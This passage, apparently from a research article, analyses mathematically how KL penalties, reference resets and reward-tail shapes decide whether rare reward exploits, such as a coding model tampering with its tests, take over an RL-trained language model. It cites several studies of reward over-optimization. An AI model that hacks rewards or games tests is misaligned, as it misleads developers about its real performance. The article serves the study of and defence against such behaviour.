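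Combining the first step with the exact minimum KL gives a much better result. Suppose there is a single prompt, only the exploit passes, and its base rate is one in a million. When the exploit's share reaches one half, the pass rate has risen by about 0.5, so K is at most 0.5/β. But a share of one half requires a KL of at least 6.2 nats. Exact gradient ascent from the reference model therefore cannot reach takeover at any β above about 0.08, close to the critical value of 0.072.

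Moya and colleagues emphasize that staying close to the reference model limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The guarantee of little hacking also requires the reference model to hack rarely. The penalty does not distinguish correct passing responses from incorrect ones, so if the two swapped places, the reward, the penalty and every update would be the same. A KL penalty alone therefore cannot guarantee that exploits become rarer while correct responses do not.

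K is an average over prompts, so it can also stay small while behaviour changes completely on a few of them. If a policy switches entirely to a one-in-a-million exploit on 1% of prompts and stays the same on the rest, K is only 0.14 nats.

### Averaging over prompts

Prompts differ in both p and Δ, so they cross the threshold at different values of β. Suppose a training set has four equally common prompts:

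| β | A: p = 10^−3, Δ = 1 | B: p = 10^−6, Δ = 1 | C: p = 10^−6, Δ = 0.5 | D: p = 10^−12, Δ = 0.5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 24% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 2% | under 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.025 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 75% |
| 0.0125 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |

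In most cells of the table, the policy either almost never exploits or almost always does, but the average across prompts rises steadily, by 21 to 26 percentage points each time β is halved. Raising the average from 10% to 90% requires reducing β by a factor of 8.6, whereas the same change on any single prompt requires a factor of at most 1.9.

Averaging over many prompts smooths the curve further. If Δ is the same for every prompt and only the base rates vary, the variance of the averaged curve is the variance of L across prompts plus the variance of the logistic curve for one prompt. The latter is π²/3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.8 nats. If base rates have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, or 4.6 nats, the averaged curve has a standard deviation of 4.9 nats and is 2.7 times as wide as the curve for one prompt. Spreads of that size are plausible, because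 just rewording a harmful query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Pretraining shows similar steps, though they occur over training time and not as β changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a smooth loss curve conceals frequent breakthroughs on small groups of similar examples. They found such groups in synthetic arithmetic and English text by splitting changes in loss along different directions of the model's weights. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context and found localized drops at widely different stages of training. The trajectories it displays were selected for a strong signal, so they show that such steps exist but not how common they are.

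Averages can mislead about exploits in the same way. In one experiment with their 64 multiplication problems, Li and colleagues had the checker accept the same wrong answer on every problem, as well as the right one. The two answers earned equal rewards, so the experiment does not show an exploit crossing the reward threshold. Over ten runs, the exploit's mean share of accepted answers went from about 13% to 16%, a change smaller than its standard error. But this average concealed differences between problems. By the end, the wrong answer was more probable than the right one on 16% of the problems, while the log-odds of the exploit, averaged over all problems, had fallen by 3.7.

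An average exploit rate of 5% could mean that the policy exploits 5% of the time on every prompt, or that it always exploits on one prompt in 20. Sixteen attempts per prompt are enough to tell these cases apart. In the first, 56% of prompts should have at least one exploit, and in the second, 5% of prompts should have 16 out of 16. The difference matters when weakening the KL penalty. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million exploit with Δ = 1, a uniform rate of 5% implies that β is 0.092, and lowering β by a third would raise the optimal policy's exploit rate to about 90% on every prompt.

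## Many exploits with graded rewards

A coding model can tamper with its tests to different degrees. It might loosen one assertion to gain a few points, or replace the whole suite to gain all of them. Learned reward models often have no maximum score, so their errors can be of any size. In such cases, exploits have a range of rewards and base rates. Exploits with larger rewards are usually rarer, and which ones the optimal policy produces most often depends on how quickly the base rate falls as the reward increases.

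Let L(r) be the log-improbability of a reward near r, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The tilt multiplies that probability by exp(r/β), so the weight of rewards near r is proportional to

exp( r/β − L(r) ).

The optimal policy therefore concentrates on reward levels where r/β − L(r) is largest. A level where this quantity is 5 nats below its maximum gets less than 1% of the best level's weight.

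### When the favoured reward slides and when it jumps

The lower convex envelope of L(r) is the shape a string would take if pulled tight underneath the curve, with reward on the horizontal axis. For a given β, r/β − L(r) is largest where the envelope has slope 1/β. Weakening the penalty by lowering β makes this slope steeper, so the maximum moves to higher rewards.

Where the string lies on the curve, the favoured reward slides smoothly. Where the curve bulges upwards, the string runs straight across the gap beneath it. The favoured reward then jumps from one end of the gap, r₁, to the other, r₂, when β falls past

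(r₂ − r₁) / (L(r₂) − L(r₁)).

With honest behaviour at r₁ and a single exploit at r₂, this is the familiar critical β, Δ/L.

The table compares two sets of exploits. Both include the same top exploit, which has an advantage of 1 and a base rate of one in a million.

| Reward advantage | Steepening set: base rate | Most common behaviour below β = | Flattening set: base rate | Most common behaviour below β = |
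| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 in 10 | 0.114 | 1 in 1,000 | never |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 0.083 | 1 in 10,000 | never |
| 0.75 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.064 | 1 in 100,000 | never |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 0.054 | 1 in a million | 0.072 |

In the steepening set, exploits become rarer by a larger factor with each step up in reward, and the optimal policy moves through them one at a time. In the flattening set, the mildest exploit is already rare and each further step up is only ten times rarer, so the policy goes straight from honest behaviour to the highest-reward exploit.

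Mild exploits therefore give a developer early warning only in the steepening set. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy exploits in 71% of attempts with the steepening set, mostly using the two mildest exploits. With the flattening set, it exploits in only 6% of attempts, and the top exploit is already the most common of the four.

### The large-deviations argument

For short tasks, the most favoured reward only roughly indicates what reward the optimal policy earns. The match becomes exact for long tasks, by an argument from large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly unusual averages become improbable.

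Suppose a response has m independent parts and its reward is the sum of theirs. The probability that the average reward per part is near x shrinks like exp(−m·I(x)), where I is the rate function. After tilting, the exponent is m(x/β − I(x)). Doubling the length of the response doubles the gap in this exponent between the x that maximizes it and any other x, so for long responses almost all the probability is near the maximizing x.

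In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealized language model that draws each token independently. Under the optimal policy, the probability that the average reward differs from its typical value by a fixed amount falls exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the approach to models in which each token depends on earlier ones.

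With independent parts, the rate function never bulges upwards, so the favoured reward can only slide. A jump again needs an all-or-nothing exploit.

### Normal tails

If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, L(r) is a parabola. The string lies on it everywhere, so there is no jump. As before, the tilt raises the mean by σ²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

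The KL divergence of this shift is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in mean reward equals σ√(2·KL). This explains why reward grows as the square root of KL in training runs, which the Bayesian reading left unexplained. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that no policy, however it is trained, can gain more than this when the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

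When honest responses and exploits both have normally distributed rewards, the wider class eventually wins. Let Δ be the difference in their mean rewards, and let σ_E and σ_H be the standard deviations for exploits and honest responses. The log-odds of the exploit under the optimal policy are

Δ/β + (σ_E² − σ_H²)/(2β²) − L.

Suppose exploits have a base rate of 1% and earn 0.2 less than honest responses on average. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.2 for exploits and 0.1 for honest responses. As the penalty weakens, the exploits' share first falls to 0.5% at β = 0.15, then rises and passes one half at β = 0.039. A developer who stopped testing at β = 0.15 would conclude that weakening the penalty reduces exploitation.

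*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) finds the same reversal when a system draws many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If wrong answers have a lower mean score but a larger spread, accuracy first rises with the number of samples, then falls. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also models the rewards for a prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions and notes that the wider one typically dominates the tail.

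In the example, the exploits that take over earn about five standard deviations more than the average exploit. The crossing point therefore depends on rewards staying normally distributed that far above the mean.

### Exponential and power-law tails

Suppose the probability of a reward above x is exp(−λx). Then L(r) is a straight line with slope λ. When β is above 1/λ, the tilted distribution is also exponential, with the lower rate λ − 1/β. Its mean grows without limit as β falls toward 1/λ.

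For λ = 10, the reference model's mean reward is 0.1. The optimal policy's mean is 0.2 at β = 0.2, 1.1 at β = 0.11 and 10.1 at β = 0.101. For β ≤ 0.1, the normalizer Z is infinite and no optimal policy exists. Large rewards still require a lot of divergence. Reaching a mean of 10.1 takes about 95 nats, or roughly one nat for each 0.1 of reward.

With a power law, the probability of a reward above x is x^(−a) for some positive a. L(r) grows only like the logarithm of r, so r/β eventually outgrows it however large β is. Z is therefore infinite at every β, and for any policy there is another with a higher penalized reward.

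### What a cap changes

With a length limit or a reward cap, Z is finite and an optimal policy exists at every β, but it can still jump.

Suppose the probability of a reward above x is x^(−2), starting from x = 1, and the scoring code counts anything above 1,000 as 1,000. One response in a million earns exactly 1,000. These responses are as rare as the earlier one-in-a-million exploit, but their reward advantage is nearly 1,000, so the critical β is about 72. Raising the cap to 10,000 makes the top reward a hundred times rarer, but the critical β rises to about 540 because the advantage grows tenfold while L grows only from 13.8 to 18.4.

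A cap on reward need not produce a jump if responses become gradually rarer towards it. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes that, for rewards with a maximum of 1, the share of responses within u of the maximum is proportional to u^(1/κ), and it estimates κ separately for each prompt. When β is small, the optimal policy's average reward is then about β/κ below the maximum, so the gap shrinks steadily as the penalty weakens.

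GRPO's standardization also works as a cap, since it limits how far one outlier can stand above its group.

### High reward for almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward, the score used in training, as the sum of true utility and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed in the paper's sense if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

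If the reference model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs one:

- Choose a high reward t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, without changing the proportions among those responses or among the rest.
- A fraction c/t of responses now earns more than t, so for large t the mean rises by at least about c.
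- The divergence is at most about (c/t) times the log-improbability of a reward above t. For a heavy tail, that log-improbability grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Under the power law x^(−2) without a cap, rewards above 10^8 have a base rate of 10^−16. A policy that earns such rewards in 0.0001 of its responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a mean reward at least 10,000 higher. Its divergence from the reference model is only 0.0027 nats, so it would score higher than the reference model under the penalized objective even at β = 3 million. If the probability of a reward above x were exp(−x) instead, earning rewards above 10^8 in the same share of responses would require a divergence of about 10,000 nats.

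The extra reward may bring no extra utility. When utility is light-tailed and the divergence is close to zero, average utility stays close to the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their result for light tails is more encouraging. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, average utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence explains why. The factor exp(reward/β) splits into one factor for utility and one for error, so the tilt favours high utility exactly as it would if the reward contained no error. Weakening the penalty can then only raise average utility. (The theorem needs tails lighter than exponential, since with an exponential tail no optimal policy exists once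 β is small enough.)

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic, and weaker conditions may not be enough. In one of their examples, utility has a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but it varies only when utility is between −1 and 1. The highest proxy rewards then come mostly from that range, so optimization leaves average utility near 1 at best instead of raising it indefinitely. (They give the limit as 0, but within the range higher utility still helps.)

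The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which could still raise utility. A training run would also have to sample the extreme responses first, which is practically impossible at a base rate of 10^−16. If a policy learned to produce them once in 10,000 attempts, a check of 1,000 responses would miss them 90% of the time, though a reward of 10^8 would stand out in the training logs.

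Bounding the reward prevents the problem but can misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would remove its incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

### How heavy the tails of reward models are

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. The shape of Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous.

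The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one earned a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about -1,340 nats. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The researchers note that there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, too many for any search to cover, and that light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

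Later measurements on ordinary text mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) sampled 5,000 rewards from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The distributions were often skewed, but their upper tails were close to a truncated normal distribution.

Tail estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores. The index is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential-like ones and negative for bounded ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores expressed as probabilities also gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the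 scores to log-odds and refitted the tails, the indices were between −0.18 and 0. The tilt depends on the tail of the reward on the scale used in training.

Optimization can also produce responses whose rewards have heavier tails than those of ordinary text. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including ones that make no sense as text. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As divergence grew, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

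Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary preference training when they artificially made the tails heavier. They raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. They used another reward model as their measure of true quality, so these runs show the two scores diverging but do not measure the loss to human users.

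### Which exploits a pool of samples can contain

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies how far a policy can safely optimize a reward model trained on limited data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses in place of humans. Models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters then learned proxy rewards from those labels.

The theory assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The achievable gain then grows like the square root of either the KL budget or the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. For 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 12.6, and a KL budget much larger than that adds little gain and risks over-optimization.

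The experiments fit the predicted dependence on data well. With exponential tilting and noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm itself explained 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for its square root, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. True rewards for the four prompts examined in detail were not normally distributed and had longer lower tails.

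Instead of training a policy, the experiments drew 8,192 responses from the reference model for each of 128 prompts, gave them equal weight, and then tilted the weights by the proxy reward. The divergence from equal weighting is at most ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which is reached when a policy always picks the same response from the pool.

An exploit with a base rate of about 1 in 2,700 has a 95% chance of appearing in a given pool. The one-in-a-million exploit has a 0.8% chance, and all 128 pools together would contain about one example of it. The scaling law therefore describes errors that the reference model already triggers fairly often, and could miss a rare exploit that would dominate the true optimum.

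If the rare exploit does appear in the pool, its frequency there overstates its true probability. A single example gives a frequency of 1 in 8,192, so the estimated L is 9.0 instead of 13.8. At Δ = 1, the exploit would take over the tilted pool at β = 0.111, although the true critical value is 0.072.

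## Whether a KL penalty prevents takeover or delays it

The tilt gives only the endpoint of exact optimization. Whether a KL penalty prevents a rare exploit from taking over or only delays it depends on how the policy reaches that endpoint.

### The exploit's path over time

Consider an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × penalized reward) at every step, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here η is the step size, and the penalized reward of a response y at step t is

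r(y) − β ln( π_t(y) / ρ(y) ).

In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) analyse this update for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. They derive it from natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures step size by the change in the policy rather than in its parameters.

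Without a penalty, t steps multiply each reference probability by exp(ηt × reward). This gives the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηt), so training longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty. With η = 0.1, the earlier table's results for the three-response coding model at β = 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 are also the results of an unpenalized run after 10, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

In the two-class case without a KL penalty, each step adds ηΔ to the exploit's log-odds. Any exploit with a positive advantage and a positive base rate therefore takes over after L/(ηΔ) steps.

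With a penalty and a fixed reference model, write ℓ for the exploit's log-odds under the policy. They start at −L, and each step changes them to

ℓ + η[ Δ − β(ℓ + L) ].

The term ℓ + L is the rise in log-odds since the start of training. Each step adds ηΔ and takes back a fraction ηβ of the rise so far. As long as ηβ is below 1, the log-odds after t steps are

−L + (Δ/β)(1 − (1 − ηβ)^t).

As t grows, this approaches −L + Δ/β, the log-odds under the tilt. If β is below the critical value Δ/L, the limit is positive and the exploit takes over after

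ln(1 − βL/Δ) / ln(1 − ηβ)

steps. At or above the critical value, the log-odds never rise above zero, however long training lasts. A penalty below the critical β therefore delays takeover, and a penalty above it prevents takeover.

For the one-in-a-million exploit with Δ = 1 and η = 0.1:

| β | Exploit's share at step 200 | Takeover | Long-run share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.8% | about step 138 | 100% |
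| 0.05 | 24% | about step 234 | 99.8% |
| 0.07 | 4.6% | about step 486 | 62% |
| 0.08 | 2.1% | never | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | never | 2.2% |

Preventing takeover here means only that the exploit stays less common than honest behaviour. At β = 0.08, the policy still ends up tampering with its tests in about one in five attempts. It is also hard to tell during training whether a given penalty will prevent takeover. At step 200, the policies trained at β = 0.07 and β = 0.08 both tamper in a few percent of attempts, but the exploit later takes over only at 0.07.

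As β approaches the critical value from below, the delay grows without limit, but slowly. Takeover comes after about 640 steps when β is 1% below the critical value, 950 steps at 0.1% below and 1,270 steps at 0.01% below. A very weak penalty barely delays takeover; at β = 0.001, the exploit takes over about one step later than it would with no penalty.

### How real updates differ

The step counts depend heavily on the idealized update, because ordinary gradient ascent moves a rare response much more slowly. In a problem with just two responses, each with its own logit, the exploit's log-odds rise by about 2ηq(1−q)Δ per step, where q is the exploit's share. Starting from one in a million with no penalty, takeover would need about five million steps instead of 138. Ordinary gradient ascent slows the effects of the penalty and the reward by the same factor, so the end point stays the same.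 Cen and colleagues compare the two kinds of update on a problem with three actions, where the natural gradient also takes a more direct path to the optimum.

The idealized update also raises the probability of responses that the policy has never sampled. *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 responses per training step. If an exploit had a base rate of one in a million on every prompt, a run sampling at that rate would first produce it after about 2,000 steps on average. A run can therefore look as if the penalty has prevented takeover when the policy has not yet sampled the exploit.

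GRPO adds another complication because it standardizes rewards, so the size of the advantage changes as the exploit becomes more common. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with pass/fail rewards and a fixed reference model. In this analysis, each round solves the penalized problem exactly, using rewards standardized by the previous policy's pass rate. Under mild assumptions, the pass rate converges to a fixed point that is always higher than the reference model's pass rate and depends on both that rate and β.

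If only the exploit passes, the pass rate is the exploit's share. For the one-in-a-million exploit at β = 0.2, one fixed point is a share of about 20%. Small updates that keep recalculating the standardization would level off there, but solving each round exactly overshoots it. At a pass rate of one in a million, the rewards' standard deviation is so small that the standardized advantage is in the hundreds, even with the small constant Mroueh adds to the variance. The first round therefore raises the exploit's share to nearly 100%, where it stays.

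In a group of 16 responses, the largest possible standardized gap is about 4, but at β = 0.2 a gap of 2.8 is enough for the exploit to take over if the policy reaches the optimum before the next recalculation. With standardized rewards, whether the penalty prevents takeover can therefore depend on both β and how far each round of optimization goes.

### Resetting the reference model

A fixed penalty prevents takeover only because the pull back towards the reference model grows as the policy moves away from it. If developers replace the reference model with the current policy, the pull drops to zero and the exploit's log-odds start rising again from their current level.

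If each cycle reaches its optimum before the next reset, it adds Δ/β to the log-odds. The effective penalty after k cycles is therefore β/k, and the exploit takes over in the first cycle for which β/k is below the critical β.

At β = 0.2, nearly three times the critical value in the worked case, each cycle adds 5 nats to the exploit's log-odds. The exploit's share rises from one in a million to 0.015% in the first cycle, 2.2% in the second and 77% in the third. At β = 1, takeover takes 14 cycles. No penalty weight prevents takeover if the resets continue indefinitely.

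More frequent resets shorten the delay, because the pull towards the reference model has less time to build up. With β = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the idealized update gives:

| Reference model | Takeover |
| --- | --- |
| Never replaced | never |
| Replaced every 400 steps | about step 871 |
| Replaced every 200 steps | about step 479 |
| Replaced every 50 steps | about step 212 |
| Replaced every 10 steps | about step 151 |

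With a reset every 10 steps, the penalty costs the exploit only 13 steps compared with no penalty.

Developers have good reasons to reset the reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the policy can move far from its initial reference model over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference periodically balances exploration against stability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a similar motive for ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training. With a fixed reference model, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence dominates the objective. ProRL therefore resets the reference model and the optimizer's internal state.

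Training stalls for the same reason that a rare exploit levels off, so a reset that lets the policy learn a rare correct solution also lets a rare exploit grow, provided the exploit still gets more reward than the behaviour it replaces.

Limiting the number of steps is another way to contain an exploit. In its second stage of reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* used rewards from a preference model only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them might lead to reward hacking. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, limiting those steps probably did much more than the penalty to prevent reward hacking. In the idealized model, 400 steps of size η without a penalty give the same policy as a fully trained run with a penalty of β = 1/(400η).

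### Moving averages and falling penalties

Some methods update the reference model gradually instead of replacing it all at once. Suppose that after each step, the reference model's log-odds move a fraction α of the way towards the policy's. The gap between them settles at ηΔ/(α + ηβ), and from then on the exploit's log-odds rise at a constant rate of

ηΔ × α / (α + ηβ)

per step. Without a penalty, the rate would be ηΔ. The penalty therefore slows the exploit by a constant factor but never stops it. With β = 0.2 and η = 0.1, takeover comes at about step 348 if α is 0.01 and about step 1,950 if α is 0.001.

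Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this build-up accumulated tilting in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. They derive the same compounding for full replacement and argue that a moving average of the model's weights, which doesn't average log-odds exactly, slows the build-up but doesn't end it. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for rendering requested text legibly. When the moving reference followed the policy quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but lost the rest of the requested scene.

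Their remedy is a second KL penalty towards the original model, which stays fixed. In the log-odds model, with a fixed penalty of weight β₀, the exploit's log-odds level off at −L + Δ/β₀. The penalty towards the moving reference affects only how fast they get there, because the moving reference eventually catches up with the policy. To prevent takeover, β₀ alone must therefore exceed the critical value.

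Zhu and colleagues also scale the fixed penalty by each image's reward, so that it constrains high-scoring images most. In their experiments, a stronger fixed penalty usually gave better-looking images but slowed training. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method that relies on a moving reference, scored higher on text accuracy than Zhu and colleagues' method (0.97 against 0.92). But it scored −0.81 on ImageReward, a separate measure of human preference, while their method matched the original model's 0.87. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison between fast and slow references is better evidence about the effect of a moving reference.

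Lowering β while keeping the reference model fixed also turns prevention into delay. Suppose a run at β = 0.1 has levelled off with the exploit at 2.2%, and developers then halve β to speed up learning. The exploit takes over about 96 steps later. Developers who had seen a stable exploit rate for thousands of steps would have little reason to expect the takeover.

### Successive training rounds

Developers often train a model in several rounds, with a new reward model or an improved test suite in each. If every round starts from the last policy and uses it as the reference model, the exploit's log-odds after k complete rounds are

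−L + Δ₁/β + Δ₂/β + … + Δ_k/β,

where each Δ is the exploit's reward advantage in that round.

Removing the reward advantage therefore does not undo what the policy has already learned. In the worked example at β = 0.2, the exploit's share reaches 2.2% after two rounds. If developers then fix the test suite so that tampering earns exactly what honest work earns, Δ is zero from that point on and the share stays at 2.2%. The share falls only if tampering earns less than honest work or developers go back to the original model, where the base rate is still one in a million.

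In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) asked whether repeated rounds of RLHF stop a policy from exploiting its reward model or only delay it. They tested several ways of carrying training over from one round to the next. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a much smaller reward model on those preferences, and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps with β = 0.0001.

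Restarting from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round, and their average score from the large reward model never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted, with preference data combined in the same way, kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after prolonged optimization. They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. These policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover.

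The KL penalty probably did little to prevent over-optimization in any of these runs. At β = 0.0001 the policies moved as far as 200 nats from the original model, and beyond that distance the first round's true score fell below zero. In later rounds, when developers restarted the policy, the true score stayed positive at similar distances, which suggests that retraining the reward models kept it from falling as far. The best results came from training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far. Even then, a small amount of over-optimization remained after four rounds, and the gains had mostly levelled off after three.

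### When resets improve the true reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues), which contains the β/k derivation, found that resets improved the trained model and worked better than a fixed penalty of β/k. A lower effective β therefore does not always lead to more hacking.

They trained models to summarize Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels for training a smaller reward model, which then scored the policy's summaries during reinforcement learning. They measured success by how often the gold model scored a policy's summary above a human-written one. In runs with resets, the reference model usually changed every 200 steps.

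| Model | Fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference model | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried six fixed values of β between 0.03 and 0.08, and resets beat all of them. They also compared a run with β fixed at 0.06 to a run with resets and β = 0.3, because five cycles at 0.3 correspond to an effective β of 0.06. At step 1,200, where they expected the two runs to match, the scores from the training reward model were similar, but the gold scores were much higher with resets.

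The β/k formula therefore predicted the training reward fairly well but not the true reward. If both runs had reached the exact optimum, they would have had the same policy and the same true reward. Their policies must have differed, so we cannot predict from the effective β alone how much a real policy exploits errors in its reward.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how training approaches each optimum. Early in a cycle, the reward rises quickly and the gradients are large. After the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles into a flatter region, where small weight changes affect the reward less. In their runs, the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries fell at the same time. Each reset starts the next cycle from a region where the reward model is more accurate, and the penalty keeps the policy close to that region.

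Two further experiments support this explanation. One kept the original reference model and lowered β to β/i in cycle i, which gives the same sequence of optimal policies as resets do. This worked better than a constant β but worse than resets, as expected if staying near the region found in the previous cycle helps. The other varied the number of steps between resets, and longer cycles generally gave higher true rewards. The theory behind the explanation is less secure because it assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes only gradually between similar actions, and neither assumption fits text well. The paper also acknowledges that the reward can be consistently wrong across a flat region.

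The benefit of resets may also depend on the task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using resets instead of a fixed reference model changed the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for the smallest Qwen model, from 27.6% to 27.1% for the middle one, and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the largest. In repeats of the whole process for the middle model with different random seeds, resets did better only in the run with the most accurate reward model.

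These experiments measure average quality and do not track an exploit with a known base rate. They also compare runs with nearly the same final effective penalty, so they do not test whether a fixed penalty above the critical β would have prevented a takeover that resets allowed. For the one-in-a-million exploit with Δ = 1, a fixed β of 0.06 is below the critical value of 0.072, so the exploit would take over the optimal policy with or without resets.

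## How other penalties and selection rules move the threshold

The KL penalty is weak against rare exploits because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of policy probability to reference probability. Other penalties grow faster or slower, and some selection rules limit the ratio directly.

### Takeover and the slope of the penalty

Suppose again that every response is either an exploit or honest, and that all responses in a class earn the same reward. For a given penalty, let D(q) be the smallest divergence of any policy that exploits with probability q. As with the KL penalty, raising q improves the objective until the slope of D reaches Δ/β. The slope never falls as q grows, so takeover happens when Δ/β exceeds the slope at q = 1/2.

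| Rule | Takeover condition | Threshold for a one-in-a-million exploit | Threshold for a one-in-a-billion exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed KL penalty | Δ/β > 2(1 − 2p) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard KL penalty | Δ/β > ln((1−p)/p) | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Square root of chi-squared | Δ/β > 1/√(p(1−p)) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Chi-squared penalty | Δ/β > 1/p − 1/(1−p) | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Cap on the probability ratio | cap > 1/(2p) | 500,000 | 500 million |
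| Best-of-n sampling | n > 0.69/p | 693,000 | 693 million |

The results in every row except standard KL are derived, not quoted from the literature. The reversed KL row follows from an optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues give, and the other rows follow from the definition of each rule.

The reversed KL divergence averages ln(ρ/π) over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy is then βρ(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the honest reward is 0 and each class has probability one half, the honest responses give Λ = 2β(1−p) and the exploits give Λ − Δ = 2βp. Subtracting gives the threshold Δ = 2β(1 − 2p).

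At Δ = 1, the critical β is therefore about 0.5, however rare the exploit is. The reference model almost never writes the exploit, so the exploit barely affects the average. Nearly all of the penalty comes from making honest responses half as likely, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Under the standard KL divergence, the penalty for the same change is 6.2 nats.

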